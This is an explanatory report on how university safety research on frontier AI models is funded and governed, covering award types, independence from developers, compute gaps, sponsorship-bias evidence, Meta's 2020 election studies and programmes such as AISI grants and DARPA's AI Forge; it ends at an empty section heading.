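# Funding and Governing University Safety Research on Frontier AI Models

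## The parties, the forms of award and what independence means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. University safety research on these models studies how they fail, how people misuse them, and whether anyone can reliably control them. A model's developer is the company that trains and controls it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Developers usually keep their best models closed, which means outsiders can send questions and read the replies but cannot examine the models themselves.

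Unlike most university research, safety research on frontier models is done on something a company owns. A computer scientist who wants to know whether a model misleads its users needs an account with the developer, which the developer can close. The developer may also be paying for the study. The closest older parallel is drug research, where the owner of the compound often pays for the trial.

The developer may also be a future employer, so a doctoral student who finds something embarrassing in a model may be writing about a company where they hope to work. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), about 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, and 32% went into academia. The industry share, which covers companies of any kind, has fallen from a peak of 77% in 2022. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024),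 in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, put average pay for an American computer science professor at $113,000 a year and pay for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000.

### The parties, and what passes between them

A project's funder may be a government body, a charitable foundation or a developer. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the mix for research on foundation models, the wider class of large general-purpose models that includes frontier models. Among papers from 2022 to 2024 that named a type of funder, 85.5% had government money, 29.3% corporate money and 10.3% foundation money, and some had more than one type. Only about 15% of papers gave funding details, so the true corporate share could be quite different. The figures also cover all kinds of foundation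 model research, and safety is a small part of that.

Some funders pay researchers through an intermediary, a body that selects projects, holds the money or grants access. An intermediary can also stand between a developer and the researchers who want to use its model.

When a professor wins a grant, the university is the legal recipient. It signs the agreement, receives the money and answers for how its staff spend it. One example is the Alignment Project, a research programme led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Under the rules in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the agreement binds the funders and the university, and it ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. The lead researcher, who designs and directs the study, must have an employment contract with the host university. PhD students usually have no such contract,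 so they can work on a project but cannot lead it. They often do much of the experimental work, but they have the least say over the terms.

The funder pays the university, which pays salaries and passes shares on to collaborators elsewhere. The developer provides access to the model, sometimes directly to an individual researcher who has accepted the same terms of service as any customer. In that case, the university's research office may never have seen the terms on which the whole project depends. Researchers share results with the funder in progress reports, with journals and the public, and sometimes with the developer before anyone else, for instance when a study has found a way around a model's safeguards. Funding and access can therefore rest on separate agreements, with different signatories and different rules for ending them, although a developer that also funds the research controls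 both.

### Gift, grant, cooperative agreement, contract

Funders pay universities under four main forms of award, which differ in who sets the work, who supervises it and who owns the results.

| Form | Who sets the work | Who supervises | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | The researcher, within a broad purpose at most | The university alone | The university |
| Grant | The researcher proposes; the funder picks among proposals | The university, which reports to the funder | Usually the university; the funder may take a licence |
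| Cooperative agreement | Researcher and funder together | Both; the funder's staff take part in the work | Usually the university; the funder may take a licence |
| Contract | The funder, in a specification | The funder, which checks delivery against the specification | Whoever the contract names, often the funder |

Usage varies between countries, and the terms of an award matter more than its title. United States federal law, for example, distinguishes a grant from a cooperative agreement by whether the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work.

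Applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether the money was an unrestricted gift or a contract. AISI replied that it "operates as grant funding", which is typically distinct from both. Unlike the recipient of an unrestricted gift, the university reports against milestones, normally receives its money monthly in arrears, and must give the funders a final report and the agreed deliverables. A contractor would face similar conditions but would be carrying out the client's specification. Under the grant, the researcher proposes the project, within published priorities, and the university owns the resulting intellectual property, subject to a licence for the programme.

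The programme also somewhat resembles a cooperative agreement, because AISI is more involved than the word "grant" suggests. It assigns each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", who helps refine the project's scope and method before the full application is submitted and typically holds monthly calls with the team once the project starts. The sponsor does not sit on the panel that assesses the application.

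### Independence as four decisions

Research is independent when no developer under study decides the research question, the method, whether money or access continues, or the publication of results. The form of award does not determine whether research meets this definition. The research question covers which risk to study and in which model. The method covers which tests the team runs and on which version of the model. Continuation covers whether money and access last until the work is done and whether they are renewed. Publication covers whether the results may be published, when, and in what words.

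Independence depends on who has the power to decide, whether or not they use it. A developer that could veto the paper has taken the fourth decision, even if it has never vetoed one. Pointing out a bug in an experiment decides nothing, and researchers would be foolish to ignore such advice.

The definition is also deliberately narrow. It covers only independence from the developer whose model is under study, so a government that funds only certain topics does not breach it. Such a government still limits what researchers do, and may not be neutral if it has staked its industrial policy on AI, but it does not own the model. A cooperative agreement with a public agency whose officials join in the work every month can therefore be more independent in this sense than a developer's gift that comes with no paperwork. When several bodies fund one programme, as in the Alignment Project, a research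 office has to check each funder against the definition.

In the simplest case, a developer gives a laboratory money with no conditions, and the laboratory uses it to study the developer's own model. The researchers choose the question and the method, and nobody reviews the paper. They formally control all three decisions, but the developer alone decides whether to give again, and it can decline without breaking a promise or giving a reason. If the first gift covers the whole study, that study is secure and only the next one is exposed to pressure. If it covers one year of a four-year doctorate, the student's salary depends on the goodwill of the company whose model the student is testing. The developer has this power whether or not it affects the findings, and how much it does so is an empirical question.

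Public funding does not make a study independent of the developer if the developer controls access to the model. If a government grant pays for eighteen months of work on a closed model and the developer withdraws access in month six, the salaries continue but the researchers have nothing left to study. The university's funding may also be at risk. Under the Alignment Project's rules, a university that cannot complete a project must notify the funders, who review the case and may stop the funding or ask for part of it back unless the university has a valid reason. Withdrawn access would presumably count as a valid reason, but a company that contributed nothing to the budget would still have ended a publicly funded study. Controlling access also lets the developer limit the research methods, since it chooses which version researchers see, how many queries they may send and which tests would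 break its terms of use. It can affect what researchers publish, too, if they expect to lose their accounts over a hostile paper.

Studies of open-weight models are the most independent of the developer. Open weights are a trained model's numerical parameters, released by the developer for anyone to download. Once a university has a copy, the developer has no practical way to switch it off and cannot watch the experiments. Licences still matter, because some developers permit only non-commercial or otherwise restricted use. The source of the computing power also affects independence. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google and Meta also develop frontier models. A laboratory that pays for its computing time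 is an ordinary customer, but one that relies on credits donated by a company whose model it studies has the same independence problem as one funded by a gift from that company.

This independence makes the research less relevant, because a finding about an open model may not hold for a closed and more capable one. The developer also still decides whether to release the next model's weights.

### The gap in resources

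A university that could build its own frontier model could study it without a developer's permission. Klyman and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that no university in the world could build one, and the gap has grown since. Of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 that Stanford HAI sorts by origin, 87 came from industry, five from industry and academia together, and one from academia alone. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count. Still, the shift toward industry is clear, since academia produced more notable models than industry until 2014.

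Computing power explains much of this. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. These are median estimates with wide margins; DeepMind's 90% range is 1.0 to 2.5 million.

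Horizon, in Texas, is the largest academic supercomputer in the United States, according to UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computing. TACC, which runs Horizon, reports 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs in operation in *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). If each does the work of three H100s, which is a generous assumption, Horizon has the equivalent of 12,000 H100s, or 0.7% of OpenAI's estimated capacity and 2% of SpaceXAI's. OpenAI used about half of its capacity in 2025 to serve customers, so Horizon's capacity is closer to 1.4% of what OpenAI has for research and development.

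Individual universities have less computing power. John (2026), in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, reports that the institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, is expanding its cluster to 1,144 GPUs. A cluster that large is exceptional for a university. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

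Public spending has not kept pace with the companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that between 2019 and March 2025 the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading government and academic machines 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them widened by roughly 40% a year. Grants have also become harder to win. Allen and Taufer note that in the 2025 fiscal year the US National Science Foundation held its total funding steady but made about 20% fewer new grants, and its funding rate fell from 26% to 19%. A laboratory that has just lost a public competition will probably be more receptive to a developer's offer of money or free computing time.

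### What universities can still study well

Much useful research needs little hardware. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers on foundation models used a median of four GPUs, about as many as the typical academic has. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very many, and most papers did not report a figure. Academics led 4,851 of the papers in their data, compared with 1,425 from industry. Nearly half of all the papers studied inference, which means running a finished model, and another 36% studied ways to adjust a model after its main training. Only 13% studied pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Pre-training studies were the only ones that used significantly more GPUs than the others.

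Much safety research is cheap enough for universities to do. With a few GPUs and an open-weight model, a university group can look for the internal computations behind a deceptive answer, or measure how little extra training it takes to remove a model's safeguards. It can also test a closed model's behaviour through ordinary queries, for as long as the developer allows. Universities are also well placed to check whether a safety test measures what it is claimed to measure, to run experiments on how people respond to AI advice, and to work on theory, which needs little hardware. Much of this work already relies on open models, and Meta's Llama was the model family used most often in the papers that Hao and colleagues collected.

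Universities need a developer's help to answer other questions. A university cannot retrain a frontier model with one part of the training changed to see where a dangerous tendency came from. It also cannot easily verify a developer's claim that a new training method made a model safer, because developers usually withhold the training code. By Stanford HAI's count, they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without it. Outsiders cannot study models that a company uses internally and has not released unless the company invites them in. A bigger grant helps very little with these questions, so researchers have to negotiate access.

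## How funding and controlled access affect research findings

It is hard to measure how often a company's control of money or access changes what researchers find. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have long compared studies by who paid for them. Studies of AI research more often count who has taken company money and which topics people work on. These counts are useful, but they don't show whether the money changed any results.

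### Company-sponsored studies in medicine

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers, each of which grouped drug or device studies by sponsor and compared the groups, and it pools those comparisons where possible. It expresses the differences as risk ratios, which here means the share of company-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

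| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

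A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. They had too little evidence on harms to draw a conclusion, and the interval is wide enough to allow for a difference in either direction. Some of the bias seems to arise when researchers write up their results, because company-sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that their own results did not support (fourth row).

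Standard measures of study quality did not explain the pattern. Company-sponsored studies were about as good as the others at randomising patients, following them up and reporting all the planned outcomes. They did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that standard assessments miss. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". Companies may also fund trials of products that they already have good reason to think will work, and this kind of comparison cannot fully rule out that explanation.

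Much of the bias may lie in the choice of research question, which quality checks don't assess. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most company-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial doesn't show whether a competitor's drug is better, however well it is randomised. The same paper reports that, in a set of research projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% examined lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% examined highly processed food. Even if all the exercise studies were accurate, together they would give a lopsided picture of why people become obese.

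Nutrition research shows a sponsorship effect too. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19.

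However, flattering results do not always benefit sponsors. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* based its conclusion on 49 studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs, done before trials in patients. Only three had purely industrial funding, so the comparison is fragile. A plausible reason for the result is that a company deciding whether to pay for a large human trial wants a cautious estimate. Developers may likewise want accurate bad news before releasing a model, but want it less once the model is on sale.

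### Company money in computer science departments

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They could determine the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77, or 52%, had received company money at some point. The other 118 had not published enough information, so the true share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 had company money, to 73%, if all of them did. When they also counted company jobs, internships and support during graduate study, the share with some financial tie rose to 84% of those with known histories.

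Among professors who had published on the ethics or social effects of AI, 19 of the 33 with known funding (58%) had received company grants or awards. The share was the same for everyone in the sample who worked on AI (48 of 83), so the figure does not indicate a problem specific to ethics research.

These figures count ties and do not measure their effects. A professor who once won a small award from Google counts the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on the company. The paper did not test whether professors with company money reached different conclusions from those without it. It argues that applicants will adjust their plans to what a funder is likely to support, even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone. That is plausible and fits the medical evidence on the choice of research questions, but the data cannot confirm it. The data also come from four elite universities and predate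 ChatGPT.

The title of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit sympathetic scientists. The most useful comparison is with the Council for Tobacco Research, which cigarette companies set up and paid for. It supported a good deal of sound science, but most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, including basic research on cancer. Abdalla and Abdalla call the analogy polarising and imperfect. They write that technology companies have probably done more good than harm, and that the damage from an algorithm is harder to trace than a death from smoking. Internal documents released through litigation also exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable evidence about technology companies. They chose the analogy partly to provoke a gut reaction, because academics who read early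 drafts could not see how funding might sway research and thought peer review was protection enough.

### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at research topics instead of funding. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people use a model, such as misinformation, bad medical advice and factual errors. About 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers touched on any of these risks.

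The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies eight, adjusted for papers with authors from several institutions. In proportion to their total output, the universities wrote nearly three times as much on the subject. The companies wrote about twice as much, proportionally, on hallucinations and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. The two groups were roughly level on persuasion, flattery of users and addictive features, and neither published much on them. The study attributes the gaps partly to commercial incentives. But the companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12% for the universities.

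The comparison is between employers, so it is weak evidence about the effect of funding. It does not sort papers by funder, and companies may have funded some of the university papers in the sample. Universities may also neglect harms in everyday use because developers hold the records of how people use their products. In that case, closed data would explain part of the shortage, regardless of who funded the research.

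Neither study provides an AI equivalent of the medical risk ratios. Calculating one would require gathering comparable safety studies, identifying who funded each, and checking whether the company-funded ones reported more favorable results for the company's model. Identifying the funders would be difficult because only about 15% of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected gave funding details. The case for expecting similar bias in AI is therefore an inference from similar incentives.

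The effect may not be the same size in AI safety research. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out that an earlier Cochrane review covered clinical trials, and that less is known about industry's effect on basic science. Much AI safety research is closer to basic science than to clinical trials. Trials follow fairly standard designs, but a team testing whether a model deceives its users has to decide what counts as deception, which leaves more room for a convenient choice. On the other hand, anyone with an account can cheaply repeat many AI experiments while the model is still available, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years.

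### Meta's 2020 US election studies

The best-documented case of controlled access comes from social media. In 2020, researchers at Meta approached two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, about studying how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. The two recruited 15 more academics. The team altered the feeds of consenting users for three months, for example by showing some of them the newest posts first instead of those chosen by Facebook's algorithm. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. The alterations greatly changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on political polarisation.

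Meta paid for the project. The academics took no money from the company and declined to become temporary employees, a common way for outside researchers to get a platform's raw data. As a result, Meta's staff held the data on individual users. The academics could check the code and watch over a shared screen while the staff ran analyses. The academics had the final say over the design, the interpretation and the wording of the papers. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent new features to test on users.

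Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he found the work rigorous and trustworthy but did not think others should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission".

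For example, the lead researchers on one paper wanted data on who follows whom, but Meta's staff told them they could not have it. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics mentioned how useful the data would have been, and a Meta researcher replied that Meta could have provided some. Another team on the same project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything, which means outsiders have to know what data exists in order to ask for it.

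Meta's researchers also influenced the order of publication. They recommended starting with the feed experiments, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects. They had a legitimate reason, since experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to be accepted by a leading journal, and the academics agreed. But the first headlines were then largely favourable to Meta, while studies less likely to reflect well on the company were still in preparation.

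Meta had no control over the papers' conclusions, but it could still publicise its own interpretation of them. Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal, adding that no serious researcher claimed social media was the only cause. The academics did stop Meta from releasing the statement before the papers came out.

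Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election, some of them to suppress false claims of voter fraud. The feed experiment had compared the newest-first feed with Facebook's normal algorithm, but the paper did not report that this algorithm had changed partway through. The study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower under the algorithm than in the newest-first feed. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

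For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that the two measures were equivalent and that the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, were in force throughout the experiment and did not affect the newest-first feed. The unmodified algorithm would then have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, about half the published difference. None of these assumptions is quite right, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge for the measures and the dates. A surge of election falsehoods may also have distorted their estimate. The algorithm might still have reduced misinformation in normal times, but probably by less than the published difference implied.

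*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the researchers stood by their process and results and noted that they had described their findings more cautiously than Meta had. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, saw no need for a correction but published an editorial to warn readers, according to the *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The full list of changes, with dates, went to a congressional committee and never became public. A leaked memo, which Jackson helped to write, describes 12 of the 63 changes. The critics also relied on Meta's data, from a dataset the company had not updated since 2022.

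A developer of a closed AI model could unintentionally cause the same problem by changing the model or its safety filters during a study. Researchers may then attribute the resulting difference to their own experiment.

### Access as a conflict of interest

The academics in the Meta project refused payment to avoid a financial conflict of interest, but they still needed the company's permission. AI researchers who have built careers on access to a developer's unreleased models likewise have a reason to avoid annoying the developer, as do colleagues who hope to get that access.

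Safety researchers disagree about how serious the conflict of interest is when a developer controls access to the models being studied. Those who favour giving outsiders the same access as a developer's own staff point out that an external researcher has no salary or shares from the company, and that the company has less control over how the work is presented than it would over an employee's. Sceptics reply that most of the conflict remains, because the access is valuable, the company can withdraw it, and people who have worked with a company's internal models will probably want to do so again. The two sides disagree about how much of an employee's bias comes from pay and how much from the wish to stay on good terms with the company, and both rely largely on intuition. The answer surely varies with how easily a researcher could switch to an open-weight model.

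Controlled access can also bias a body of research even when every researcher is honest. A developer that chooses who gets access may prefer researchers whose past work it found reasonable. These researchers will report what they believe, but those with other suspicions will not have had the chance to investigate them. The Meta project drew on scholars already connected with Social Science One, a body that arranges academic access to platform data, so one could argue that Meta had vetted them in advance. Wagner noted, though, that some of them were longstanding critics of the company.

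Readers are unlikely to notice when a researcher depends on a company for special access. A funding declaration would correctly show that the researcher took no company money, but it might omit the access.

### What developers add, and the agendas of other funders

Researchers who refuse to work with developers give up valuable access and knowledge. Wagner thought the Meta papers would have been impossible without the company, and the later papers support his view. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, the team removed political advertisements from users' feeds for six weeks before the election, including the feeds of 25,925 people on Instagram. Meta's staff also knew how the company stored its data and, Wagner observed, were generous with advice on methods. AI developers similarly know how they trained a model and which earlier versions misbehaved, which an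 outsider working alone could spend months rediscovering.

Outside researchers can sometimes run experiments on a platform without the company's help. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, published in 2025 by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, says that experiments on platform features generally need the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give. It discusses a newer study in which researchers changed the ranking of posts expressing partisan animosity and found that this altered how hostile people felt towards the other party. The Meta team had found no such effect, but it tested different changes in a different setting, so the results do not contradict each other.

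Governments and foundations also bring biases. In the opinion piece *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, Varma (2026) argues that public agencies increasingly match their grants to industry's priorities, encouraged by talk of an AI race with China. She does not measure this effect. She also cites press reports that Sheffield Hallam University in Britain halted a human rights project after pressure linked to the Chinese authorities, an example of how income from student fees can also constrain research.

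Foundations often start from a view about which dangers matter most. Strauss and colleagues argue that a philosophy centred on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) spread from company laboratories into universities and drew attention away from present harms. Three foundations funded their own work, and the list of high-risk topics they searched for has no category for biological weapons or loss of control over AI. A foundation worried about those dangers would have drawn up a different list and found different gaps. A laboratory whose next grant depends on a foundation's alarm about AI may also be slow to publish a reassuring result, although this too is inferred from incentives. Critics of company funding can also have backers with a stake in the issue. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Google dismissed a critical report on its links with academics because Oracle, a rival, funded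 the group that produced it.

A researcher turned down by one foundation can apply to another with different concerns, or to a government, but only the developer can grant access to a closed model.

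## Government programmes for university safety research

Governments mainly support safety research by paying for it, though the United States has also begun to arrange access to models. Some public money comes from research councils, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which exist to fund science and rely on other scientists to judge proposals. Some comes from security agencies, which pay for research they expect to use. Britain's AISI resembles both, since it tests models for national security risks and makes grants to academics.

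| Programme | Award | Who sets the topics | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | Up to £200,000 | AISI, broadly | AISI |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | Up to £200,000 | AISI, in a list of questions | AISI |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | Grants lasting several years | NSF, broadly | NSF staff, after peer review |
| AI Forge (US) | Up to $1.5 million for one year in the first cycle | Agencies and companies, in a list revised every six months | A Governing Council |
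| European Research Council Starting Grant | Normally up to €1.5 million over five years | The researcher | Panels of scientists |

### Britain's small grants

AISI opened the Systemic AI Safety Grants in October 2024 with UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils. Systemic safety concerns the institutions and services that come to depend on AI, such as hospitals and banks, more than faults in any one model. Lead applicants had to work for a British organisation but could bring in partners from abroad. The research councils helped run the competition, and AISI chose the final 20 projects. The first round had a budget of £4 million, enough for 20 awards at the maximum of £200,000.

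These are seed awards, large enough to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing. If a postdoctoral researcher costs a university £100,000 a year with overheads, the maximum award pays for one researcher for two years, with nothing left for equipment or travel. A team with a promising result then has to find more funding to continue. But small awards also limit the funder's risk, so it can back unusual ideas and people new to the field. Systemic projects also tend to need less from developers than other safety research. For example, someone studying how doctors check the output of an AI tool needs the hospital's cooperation more than the developer's.

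In March 2025 AISI launched the £5 million Challenge Fund, enough for at least 25 projects. Universities and non-profits in Britain or abroad could apply. AISI set a narrower agenda this time, prioritising questions about model safeguards, how to keep AI systems under control and aligned with their designers' intentions, and how society can withstand misuse. AISI's staff test frontier models, so they know which questions their tests have left open, but they are also likely to overlook questions that don't come up in their testing. AISI has since put more money into the Alignment Project.

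### A research council with a private partner

NSF launched the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023 with a planned budget of $20 million. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and its partner Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is a machine with at least one component trained on data, such as a driverless car. Applicants had to address the safety of the whole system, and NSF ruled out proposals in which safety would improve only as a by-product of better performance. In October 2023, NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million.

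The researchers dealt only with NSF, which put their proposals through its usual peer review, so private money enlarged a public programme without requiring a second application. The money also gave a foundation some influence over what a public agency chose to fund, because a research council with many claims on its budget is more likely to open a call when someone offers to share the cost. This does not breach independence as defined here, since neither partner was a developer, but it makes the programme's survival depend on two organisations, either of which could withdraw.

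### How companies and agencies set AI Forge's agenda

AI Forge offers much more money per year than the other awards in the table, and it gives developers a much larger role. It is a joint programme of NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. The two agencies work with a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates AI models. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when the programme began, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

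The idea came from *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, which called for DARPA to lead a programme of this kind. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. According to *AI Forge*, DARPA's programme guide for researchers, the participants agreed on the problems that university teams should work on. *AI Forge* argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return.

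The guide lists 15 challenges in three areas: interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system within the limits people set) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attack). DARPA said it would revise the list every six months. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the second edition has nine challenges and a fourth area, AI assurance, which concerns the evidence needed to justify trusting a system with a particular task. GovSignals runs the programme's online platform.

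NSF and DARPA describe AI Forge as a forum in which universities, companies and government agencies will "fund, guide, and manage" projects led by universities. In DARPA's 1 June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge argues that some research needs both companies, which have the large models and computing power, and universities, which do deep research and train the next generation. He says neither side can easily do this research alone. His argument is hard to dispute, given how little computing power universities have.

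### Getting into the programme

On the same day, DARPA issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which asked universities to describe their capabilities within three weeks. Each university could submit only one response, and DARPA would not read submissions from individual professors. The vice president for research, the provost or someone of similar rank had to authorise the response. The research office therefore had to decide whose work to present. The office at the University of Colorado Boulder, for example, collected information from interested researchers and prepared a joint response.

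Besides their scientific record, DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified research, which defence contractors they worked with, and whether they had ever signed a subcontract containing government terms within 30 days of selection. It told them not to respond if they would not share the resulting intellectual property with other members of the forum. It also warned them that it would show their answers to outside advisers, who could include national security representatives of frontier AI companies once those companies joined. A university that described an unpublished method for exposing a model's faults might therefore have disclosed it to the model's developer, although DARPA did tell universities to leave out confidential material they were not authorised to share.

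DARPA received nearly 130 responses. It now also had to turn a list of interested universities into a working competition, and a nonprofit organisation, Riverside Research, administers the process. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains the stages:

1. Riverside Research sends a call for proposals to the universities in the forum.
2. Each interested university submits a five-page abstract, with supporting forms and a signed letter of endorsement.
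3. Riverside passes the abstracts to the programme's Governing Council, which chooses teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
4. The council makes the final selection after the presentations.
5. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each chosen university. The project then runs for 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

A university can submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it sends several, Riverside evaluates only the first that meets the requirements. Universities could easily get this wrong, because the earlier request for information counted the latest submission instead. Professors can send abstracts themselves once the administration has signed the endorsement letter, so a university that signs two letters may end up with two professors competing to submit first. It needs to hold an internal competition before signing. A professor who loses can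 still join another university's team without using up the home university's place.

The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their working time on the project. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers working in the United States can take part, even as technical leads. All noncitizens, including permanent residents, must file a separate justification and identity documents and get government approval before the Pitch phase. American AI laboratories employ many students and postdocs on temporary visas, so a professor may have to choose team members based on who can get approval in time. National laboratories and federally funded research centres cannot participate, but companies can join as subcontractors if Riverside approves.

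### The money and the models

DARPA's request for information described several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or higher and lasting up to a year. The first call for proposals capped awards at $1.5 million, including overheads. At an overhead rate of 55% of direct costs, that leaves about $970,000 for salaries, student support, travel and other direct costs. The cap does not cover computing. Applicants separately estimate the cloud computing and model credits they need, and the first cycle has no fixed ceiling for either.

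For many laboratories, access to computing and models may be more useful than the cash. A project with $1.5 million could hire several good researchers and still be unable to run its experiments on a frontier model at any scale. The programme promises cloud support, but its guidance for applicants does not specify how deeply researchers can inspect each company's models. A team that wants to study internal computations should find this out before writing an abstract.

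Competition could be severe. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions. If half of them submit an abstract in each of two cycles a year, and the programme makes ten awards across both, about 8% of abstracts will succeed, less than half of NSF's recent overall success rate. Ten awards is a guess at what DARPA means by "several", and fewer universities may apply once they have seen the conditions. The abstracts are short, but teams that reach Pitch Day generally pay for their own travel.

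In late August 2026, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* page showed no active projects or published results, although the first cycle had closed. In late November, the programme's front page still gave 23 October as the date for the next schedule. Delays are common in new programmes, but they are awkward in one that asks universities to have contracts and staff ready at short notice.

### What developers can decide in AI Forge

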